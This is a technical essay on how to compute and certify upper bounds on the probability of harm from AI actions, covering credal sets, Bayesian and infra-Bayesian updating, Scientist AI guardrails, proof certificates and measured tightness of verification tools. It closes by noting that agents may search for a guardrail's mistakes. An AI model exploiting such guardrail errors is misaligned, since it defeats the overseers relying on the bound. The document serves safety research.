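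The triangle is also an ε-contamination class, in which every member mixes a reference prior of 1/3 for each theory with a share ε = 0.7 of some other prior. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* calls a search over such a class a global analysis. A local analysis calculates how fast the answer changes as the prior moves slightly away from the reference. Moving 1 per cent of the prior onto C raises the probability of harm by about 0.00006. At that rate, an ε of 0.7 would give a probability of 0.0079, less than half the correct 0.0166, so a local analysis is a poor substitute for a global one when the prior could be badly wrong.

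A set of priors shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of prior, but the estimate from each prior is still an average over theories, so no single theory is enough to trigger a veto. If C is true, the probability of harm is 0.2, and the upper probability of 0.0166 is too low by a factor of twelve.

A credal set can be turned back into a single prior by putting a prior over its members, but this loses the range of estimates. Equal weights on the three vertices average to a prior of 1/3 for each theory, which gives the single estimate of 0.0038 again. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) makes a similar point about choices between bets on marbles of unknown colour. An agent that disliked unknown odds differed in at least one choice from every Bayesian agent in the comparison, including those with priors over the possible colours.

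### Weights on credal sets

A designer can also put a single prior over hypotheses that are each a credal set. Learning then changes the weights of the hypotheses, but each hypothesis still leaves some probabilities unspecified.

Bayes' rule requires a single likelihood, but a credal set gives the data a range of probabilities. For example, the hypothesis that anything might happen gives every observation a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. An update based on lower probabilities would eliminate this hypothesis immediately. If someone tosses a fair coin ten times, the correct theory gives the resulting sequence a probability of 1/1,024, so an update based on upper probabilities would favour the vague hypothesis over the correct theory by about a thousand to one.

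Infra-Bayesianism uses a likelihood that depends on what the agent still has at stake:

likelihood = worst-case value if the agent earns 1 after the observation − worst-case value if it earns 0

Both terms include what the agent would have earned if the observation had not occurred. The result is always between the lower and upper probabilities of the observation. It equals the lower probability if those earnings would have been 0, and the upper probability if they would have been 1. In the water-pump example, the warning light came on with probability 0.5 or 0.2, and its likelihood was 0.5.

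Suppose a routine hypothesis puts the probability of harm between 0.001 and 0.01 in every trial, and lets it vary from trial to trial. A dangerous hypothesis puts it at 0.2. Their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the upper probability of harm in the next trial is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029

The agent earns 1 if no trial ever causes harm and 0 otherwise, so the likelihood of harmless trials under each hypothesis is their lower probability. For 20 harmless trials, this is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, under the routine hypothesis and 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, under the dangerous one. The weight of the dangerous hypothesis falls to about 0.0016, and the upper probability of harm falls to 0.0103. Further harmless trials can bring the upper probability closer to 0.01 but never below it, because the routine hypothesis assigns no weights to the probabilities in its range.

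Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, likewise separate what an agent can learn from what it has given up trying to learn. In one of their examples, the agent draws a ball in each period from a new urn of five balls, each black or white. A single coin toss at the start decides the colour of one ball in every urn. A different administrator picks the other four each time, and must include at least one of each colour. The agent can eventually learn the result of the coin toss, but even if it is sure that the toss made that ball black, the probability that the next draw is black could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8.

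Designers can also reverse the arrangement and put weights within hypotheses but not between them, as Aryal and colleagues did in their experiment with risky worlds. Their software can nest weighted and unweighted mixtures in any order.

This translation can represent both known and unknown odds. But several hypotheses can be true at once, and the infra-Bayesian likelihood depends on the agent's goals, so a weight of 0.9 no longer means that a hypothesis has a 90 per cent probability of being true. The theorem that protects the true theory in Scientist AI therefore does not automatically carry over.

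### From a learned posterior to a certificate

Bengio and colleagues intend their harm bound for the verifier in the design of Dalrymple and colleagues. A plausible set could therefore serve as the world model for a Safeguarded AI certificate, in four steps:

1. Choose δ, learn a posterior from the data and compute the plausible set.
2. Write each plausible theory in the verifier's language.
3. Prove that under every one of these theories, the probability of harm during the planned deployment is at most some number q.
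4. Report δ + q as the overall limit.

Like the earlier limit on total risk, this limit includes δ because the true theory may be missing from the set. When δ is 0.05, the set contains A and B, q is 0.01 for a single action, and the overall limit is 0.06.

A proof checker can confirm only the 0.01. The 0.05 comes from a theorem about learning, so the certificate must include it as a premise. The designers must also choose δ before they see the data. In this example, a δ just above 0.03 would still exclude C and reduce the limit to just over 0.04, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold if they choose δ afterwards to get a convenient set.

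Writing the theories in the verifier's language may be the hardest step. In the 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple hoped for languages that could express differential equations, causal models and probabilistic programs, including language models. He also wanted them to support proofs that a simple model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one, meaning that it includes every behavior of the detailed model. Replacing a learned theory with a sound abstraction cannot lower q, so the limit stays valid. If the simple model only approximates the theory, the designers must add the largest possible error in the probability of harm.

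### When new data arrive

A certificate covers the plausible set as it was at the time of the proof, while Scientist AI recalculates the set after each observation. No single operation is the correct way to update a credal set, according to *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025), and the choice of operation can matter a great deal.

Suppose the guardrail allows the action in the three-theory example and it causes harm. The probability of this outcome was 0.2 under C, 0.01 under B and 0.001 under A. The posterior of C therefore rises from 0.01 to about 0.53.

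| Method | Harm estimate before | Harm estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Average, starting from equal priors | 0.0038 | 0.108 |
| Worst case over priors of at least 0.1 | 0.0166 | 0.180 |
| Plausible set, rebuilt with α at 0.016 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Fixed hull of A and B, updated by Bayes' rule | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The fixed hull's upper probability would stay at 0.01 even after ten harmful outcomes in a row. The designers dropped C when they formed the hull, and Bayes' rule can't give weight to a theory that no member of the set includes. The hull and the plausible set match at translation, but their upper probabilities can differ by a factor of twenty after one observation.

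Epstein and Schneider's agent also reconsiders theories that it has discarded. After every observation, it recalculates each theory's likelihood from all the data so far and keeps the theories whose likelihood is at least α times the highest. If each theory specifies a single value of the unknown quantity, this rule is approximately a standard statistical test, and an α of about 0.15 corresponds to the conventional 5 per cent level. Because discarded theories can return, the range of beliefs can grow. In a simulation of the urns with an α of 0.001, the range for the colour of the coin ball widened between the fifth and twentieth draws, although the share of black balls stayed at 60 per cent.

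A designer could discard theories permanently and keep the guarantee in Bengio and colleagues' theorem, with bounds that are at least as tight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in the plausible set at every time, so it would never be discarded. But if misleading data did remove the true theory, only a guardrail that rebuilt the set could recover it.

Discarding theories can also make a worst case less cautious than an average. Heyen (2014), in *Learning under Ambiguity*, shows this for Epstein and Schneider's method. An urn contains a black ball, a white ball and a third ball of unknown colour. An agent that starts with every possible prior draws a black ball and puts it back. With α at 0.8, it keeps only the priors that gave the third ball at least a 60 per cent chance of being black. After it updates these, its lowest probability that the next ball is black is 7/12. A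 Bayesian who started with even odds on the third ball's colour would give 5/9, which is lower. Heyen proves that, for every value of α, some urn and series of draws produce the same reversal.

Scientist AI's plausible set has the same weakness. If C gave harm a probability of 1 instead of 0.2, the posterior average would be 0.0118. With α at 0.016, the set would still exclude C, so the bound meant to cover the worst case would be only 0.01, which is below the average. A guardrail could avoid this by using whichever number is higher.

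### Weighted worst cases

The plausible set treats its members alike, but Bengio and colleagues' weak bound keeps the posterior weights. It multiplies each hypothesis's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that hypothesis, then takes the largest product. Researchers in economics and computer science have developed similar ways to combine weights with worst cases.

In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2013) attach a weight to each distribution in a set. They update on data by multiplying each weight by the probability its distribution assigned to the data, then rescaling so that the largest weight is 1. If A, B and C start with equal weights, their updated weights are 1, 0.1 and about 0.011. These are their posteriors divided by 0.90, so C has the largest product of weight and harm probability, as it does in the weak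 bound.

Halpern and Leung apply the weights to regret, which is how much worse an option is than the best alternative. Suppose a doctor can either treat a patient, with the probability of harm that each of the three theories gives, or wait, with a probability of harm of 0.025 under all three. Treating is worse than waiting only under C, by 0.175, which the weight reduces to about 0.002. Waiting is worse than treating by 0.024 under A, which has full weight. Minimising the largest regret therefore favours treatment with the weights and waiting without them.

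In the 2012 version of the paper, they prove that the order in which evidence arrives does not affect the weights. They also warn that this kind of updating is suitable only when the source of data is stable. If someone might toss a coin with a different bias in each round, earlier results do not help predict which distribution will produce the next one. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) contrasts the method with updating each distribution separately, which leaves the weights unchanged, so C would keep a weight of 1 however badly it fitted the data. Hill's *Updating confidence in beliefs* (2022) develops a more general rule, under which people keep the conditional beliefs they are most confident of and give up those they are less confident of. Applying Bayes' rule to every prior and selecting priors by maximum likelihood are both special cases of this rule.

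Chateauneuf and Faro (2008), in *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions*, use both weights and a cut-off. They identify the conditions under which a person's preferences amount to ranking each option by

the lowest value of (expected utility under a prior) / (confidence in that prior)

among priors whose confidence reaches a threshold. Dividing by a low confidence makes a prior less likely to determine the minimum, much as multiplying by a low posterior makes a theory less likely to determine the weak bound. The threshold resembles the rule for entering the plausible set.

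However, the two formulas are not equivalent. Suppose utility is the probability of avoiding harm, and the confidence in A, B and C is 1, 0.1 and 0.011. The scores are 0.999 for A, 9.9 for B and about 72 for C. A alone determines the minimum, whereas C determines the weak bound. Chateauneuf and Faro also derive confidence from a person's preferences, whereas a posterior depends on the prior and the data.

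### Partial theories

A complete theory of all the data would usually be too large to compute with, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues hope to use partial explanations. These resemble the infra-Bayesian hypotheses of Appel and Kosoy, which also leave some probabilities unspecified. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) emphasises that an agent learning with such hypotheses has to discover which credal set is correct. In smoothed online learning, a related field, the agent knows the set from the start.

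One difference is that Bengio and colleagues have in mind stories about what could go wrong. A story about a stuck valve that floods a building can reveal a danger, but it can't put an upper bound on the total probability of harm, because harm could happen in other ways. A partial hypothesis gives an upper bound only if it limits all the ways harm could happen.

A harm bound would also need a guarantee that the guardrail rarely discards a true hypothesis. The supermartingale argument for complete theories can supply one if the upper probability takes the place of the likelihood. After each observation, the guardrail calculates

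probability under an ordinary forecast / upper probability under the hypothesis

and multiplies together all the ratios so far. If the hypothesis is true, the true probability of each observation is no greater than its upper probability, so the expected value of each ratio is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the product then has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. The guardrail can discard hypotheses whose product reaches 1/δ, and use the highest upper probability of harm among the rest as its bound.

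Vague hypotheses are a serious obstacle to this, though it doesn't require a complete true theory. Suppose the forecast gives each trial a 99 per cent chance of being harmless, and δ is 0.05. The hypothesis that the harm rate is between 10 and 20 per cent gives a harmless trial an upper probability of 0.9, so the guardrail discards it after 32 harmless trials. The hypothesis that the rate is at most 20 per cent gives a harmless trial an upper probability of 1, so no number of harmless trials can remove it. While it remains on the list, the harm bound cannot fall below 0.2. The designers would have to leave out hypotheses this vague and make sure that at least one of the more precise hypotheses they kept was true.

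## How valid and how tight are the resulting bounds?

The table compares the four main kinds of harm bound.

| Bound | Guarantee | Assumption behind it | Error that breaks it | Could anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | Matches the frequency of harm on average, over many cases | The posterior weights are right | A dangerous theory has too little weight | Yes for common harms, by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but rarely for catastrophes |
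| Highest harm probability in the plausible set | Valid for every action at every time, with probability at least 1 − δ | The true theory is on the list and its prior exceeds α/δ | The true theory is missing, or its prior is smaller than assumed | Sometimes, if every plausible theory predicts the data badly |
| Certified credal set | Valid for every distribution in the set | Some member gives harm at least its true probability | A range is too narrow, or the model omits a cause | Sometimes, if observations conflict with the model |
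| Coverage bound | Too low in at most a stated share of uses, such as 5 per cent | The tests resemble later use | Conditions change, or the system behaves differently in tests | Usually only after harm in use |

Ammann proposes catching errors in a world model through run-time monitoring, which checks whether new observations are consistent with the model. Monitoring catches errors more slowly when the relevant events are rarer. Suppose a power-grid model says that the normal state leads to strain with probability at most 0.08 per step, when the true figure is 0.12. A gambler who bets optimally against the model typically needs about 300 steps to turn £1 into £20. If the model instead says that the probability of a blackout is at most 0.001 per step, when the true figure is 0.0015, the gambler needs about 28,000 steps, during which about 40 blackouts will happen.

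### The price of a small prior

The plausible-set bound can stay loose for a very long time if the true theory is complicated. Suppose the theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, which is only about 125 characters of plain text. If the prior halves with every bit, the theory's prior probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With δ at 0.05, α must be below 0.05 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁴.

A false rival of the same length has the same prior as the true theory, so the ratio of their posteriors depends only on how well they fit the data. Each bit of evidence for the true theory doubles the ratio in its favor, and the rival leaves the plausible set only when the evidence favors the true theory by about 1,004 bits. If an average observation provides 0.1 bits, this takes about 10,000 observations. Flips of a fair coin provide evidence at this rate against a theory that gives heads a probability of 0.68.

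The rival loses its influence on the posterior average much sooner. After about 66 observations, it typically has only a hundredth of the two theories' combined weight. For the remaining 9,900 or so observations, it hardly affects the average but can still determine the worst case. If the rival claims that some untried action is certain to kill people, the guardrail blocks that action throughout.

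The extra caution is valuable when the false theory is simpler than the true one. A false theory of 10 bits starts 990 bits ahead. If the true theory gains 0.1 bits per observation, it needs about 9,900 observations to catch up. Until then, the average mostly follows the false theory, and it will be too low if that theory underestimates harm. The plausible set contains the true theory at the start and, with probability at least 0.95, after every later observation. But the false theory also stays in the set for about 20,000 observations.

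### What a user can claim

Because the prior of the true theory is unknown, a user who has chosen α can state δ only for an assumed maximum length. For an α of one in a billion, the theorem of Bengio and colleagues gives these figures:

| Assumed maximum length of the true theory | Probability that the set ever excludes it |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | At most about 0.001 |
| 25 bits | At most about 0.034 |
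| 28 bits | At most about 0.27 |
| 30 bits or more | No guarantee |

The user can therefore claim that if the true theory is on the list and takes no more than 25 bits, the method has at most about a 3.4 per cent chance of ever giving a bound that is too low. The claim is unsupported without that condition. This limit on the chance of failure also depends on the language used to write the theories. If a different language lengthened the true theory from 25 bits to 28, the limit would rise eightfold.

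The alternative rule, which compares each theory's posterior with its own prior, makes this guess unnecessary. It does not reduce the evidence needed in the example, because once the true theory has nearly all the posterior, the equal-length rival must still fall about 1,004 bits behind.

The Predictor's safety theorem is relative to the posterior, so a user of the Predictor can claim less about the real world. A stricter safety limit may even weaken the theorem's guarantee. Bengio and colleagues point out that lowering the permitted increase in harm usually makes more Predictors count as dangerous, which can raise the upper bound on the probability of training one.

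The proper claim for a certified credal set is that the probability of harm is at most a given value under a named world model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) qualifies its claims in a similar way for groups of AI agents that pass work to one another. Each certificate specifies its assumptions, the kinds of task, the model versions and the arrangement of the agents, and does not cover the system after someone upgrades a model.

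### The price of time

Even a precise bound on one step may be of little use over a long deployment. Suppose a credal set puts the probability of harm at each step between 0.001 and 0.002, given that no harm has happened yet.

| Number of steps | Lower probability of harm | Upper probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.993 | Almost 1 |

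Knowing the risk per step more precisely would narrow the range after 1,000 steps, but the system would still be unacceptable because even the lower end is 0.63.

A posterior average accumulates differently, because each harmless action shifts weight towards the theories that predict less harm. In the three-theory example, the average probability of harm is 0.0038 for the first action. Using that figure for each of 1,000 actions would give a 0.98 probability of at least one harm. The correct average over the theories is only 0.67, because theory A has 90 per cent of the weight and gives a probability of 0.63. After 100 harmless actions, theory C has almost no weight and the average for the next action falls to about 0.00135.

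The plausible set of A and B gives an upper probability of harm of more than 0.9999 over 1,000 actions, because the risk under B is 0.01 per action. The designers can find out whether B is true only by continuing to act or by finding safer evidence.

These calculations use the probability of harm at each step given that none has happened yet. If the designers know only each step's overall probability, they have to add those probabilities. For 1,000 steps at 0.002 the sum is 2, so the only bound they can prove is 1.

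### Components that may fail together

The same problem arises when designers combine components without knowing how the failures are related. If two failures have probabilities p and q, the Fréchet bounds give the full range of possibilities:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p, q)

max(p, q) ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, p + q)

Maurice Fréchet published work on such bounds in 1935. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Frechet Bounds* (2025) also cites an 1854 book by George Boole. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves versions of the bounds for any number of conditional events.

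Suppose a pump fails with probability 0.01 and its backup with probability 0.02.

| Event | Lowest probability | If failures are independent | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 0.02 | 0.0298 | 0.03 |
| Both fail | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

If one failure is enough to cause harm, not knowing how the failures depend on each other barely raises the bound above the probability of harm for independent failures. If harm requires both failures, the bound is fifty times the probability for independent failures. It equals the first pump's failure probability, so installing a backup doesn't lower the bound.

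Assumptions about the dependence between components can decide whether a system passes. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) analyses a pressure tank that must fail with probability at most one in 10,000. With no assumption about dependence, the failure probability could be anything from about 0.000025 to 0.00019, so the tank might meet the requirement or miss it by almost a factor of two. When nobody can justify a model of the dependence, *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) recommends searching over the credal set of all joint distributions that agree with what is known about each component.

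AI agents that check one another's work can be far from independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same language model, both failed in 90 per cent of the tasks where at least one did. With this overlap, two agents that each failed 40 per cent of the time would both fail in about 38 per cent of tasks, compared with 16 per cent if they were independent. Giving the second agent a different model significantly reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company made no significant further difference.

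### How structure narrows the range

Designers can tighten the bound if they know why components fail together. Suppose the two pumps share a power supply that fails with probability 0.001, stopping both, and that their other failures are independent. If their total failure probabilities are still 0.01 and 0.02, both fail with a probability of about 0.0012. This is about six times the figure for full independence but only about an eighth of the Fréchet bound. The designers must then defend the claim that the pumps have no other common cause of failure.

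Measurements can replace part of that claim. If each of a task's four stages succeeds 75 per cent of the time and nothing is known about how the stages depend on each other, the probability that all four succeed could be as low as zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues record how often particular groups of stages succeed together, calculate confidence intervals for those frequencies, and find the joint distribution within those intervals that gives the lowest probability of overall success. On data from a four-stage system, the success rates of single stages and pairs gave a lower bound of 0.2455. Adding the rates for groups of three raised it to 0.4116.

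Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence is riskier. In one example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, each of three stages succeeds with probability 0.6, and each pair succeeds together with probability 0.465. A standard model fits these figures perfectly and gives a probability of 0.392 that all three succeed, but under other joint distributions with the same figures, that probability is as low as 0.330. If 0.330 is the true value, more data on single stages and pairs only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the probability that the interval's lower limit is valid then tends to zero. A misspecified posterior can similarly concentrate around a wrong answer as data accumulate.

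Known structure also helps when engineers learn an interval Markov model from data. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri and Soudjani (2026) assume that the coordinates of the next state are independent given the current state and action, so they can estimate each coordinate separately. With four coordinates and ten ranges for each, each state-action pair needs 40 probabilities instead of 10,000. In their experiments, this raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points. The guarantee could fail if the coordinates are not independent, for example because a single gust of wind pushes a robot along two of them at once.

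Scientist AI also has a composition problem. Bengio and colleagues prove their safety theorem for a single Predictor and leave open whether the guarantee holds when several Predictors interact.

### Measured tightness in verification

*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026), a software tool that builds interval Markov models from a simulator, provides some of the clearest recent measurements. Like the sampling method of Badings and others (2022), it divides continuous states into regions and samples the moves between them, but the user does not need to know the system's dynamics. Its lower bound on the probability that a controller completes its task holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, provided the user supplies a correct limit on how quickly nearby states can move apart.

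Badings and colleagues also ran each controller 1,000 times in simulation. These are results for the tool's standard interval models, with the number of samples given per region and action:

| Task | Guaranteed success, 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a mass to a target | 0.917 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Drive a car up a hill | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
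| Keep a temperature in range | 0.021 | 0.302 | 0.548 | 0.993 |

Every guaranteed figure was below the success rate in simulation, so the experiment revealed no invalid bounds. But many of the bounds were loose. Even with the most samples, the tool guaranteed only that the car would fail at most 2.6 per cent of the time. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the 3/n rule gives a limit of 0.3 per cent, although at lower confidence. The best result on any task allowed a failure probability of about 0.001, ten times the limit in Dalrymple's example specification.

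The hill task is difficult partly because small uncertainties accumulate over the many steps the car needs to reach the top. The largest test had about 250,000 regions and three actions, and used about 75 billion simulated transitions. A laptop built the model in about 17 minutes, but nobody could collect that many observations from a hospital or a national power grid. If a designer uses a simulator instead, the guarantee is about the simulator. The benchmark systems also had at most four dimensions.

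More data do not always help. On a second temperature task, the standard method guaranteed nothing even with 100,000 samples, although its improved version reached 0.738. The standard method is loose partly because it gives every rarely visited region its own small upper probability, and the adversary can use all of them at once. With 500 such regions, each with an upper probability of 0.0001, the adversary can send the system to one of them 5 per cent of the time. The improved version also limits the total probability of each group of neighbouring regions.

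*Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that, as samples accumulate, the results of a related method approach the true system's probability of success to within an error the user can adjust. This suggests that a sufficiently detailed model could eventually give tight bounds, but a more detailed model has more regions to sample.

### Measured tightness in learned guardrails

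Tightness is harder to measure for a guardrail that relies on a trained neural network, because the comparison requires the true probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues knew this probability in the exploding-bandit experiment, but they calculated the posterior exactly, so their results include no network error. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues contains no experiments with a trained Predictor, so it does not show how far a Predictor's harm estimates would be from the posterior or from the truth.

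In their tests on real language models, Rahman and colleagues checked whether failures stayed within budget but did not measure how far a bound exceeds the true risk of a particular action.

Researchers could measure how valid and tight a learned guardrail's bounds are by repeating the same action from the same starting state in a simulator. If the guardrail gave a bound of 1 per cent and the true probability of harm was 0.1 per cent, 10,000 repetitions would produce about ten harms, enough to show that the bound was roughly ten times too high. For a bound of one in a million, they would need about three million harmless repetitions just to confirm validity with 95 per cent confidence. They would also have to test the actions that an agent finds when it searches for the guardrail's mistakes, since an average over ordinary actions might not reveal the largest errors.
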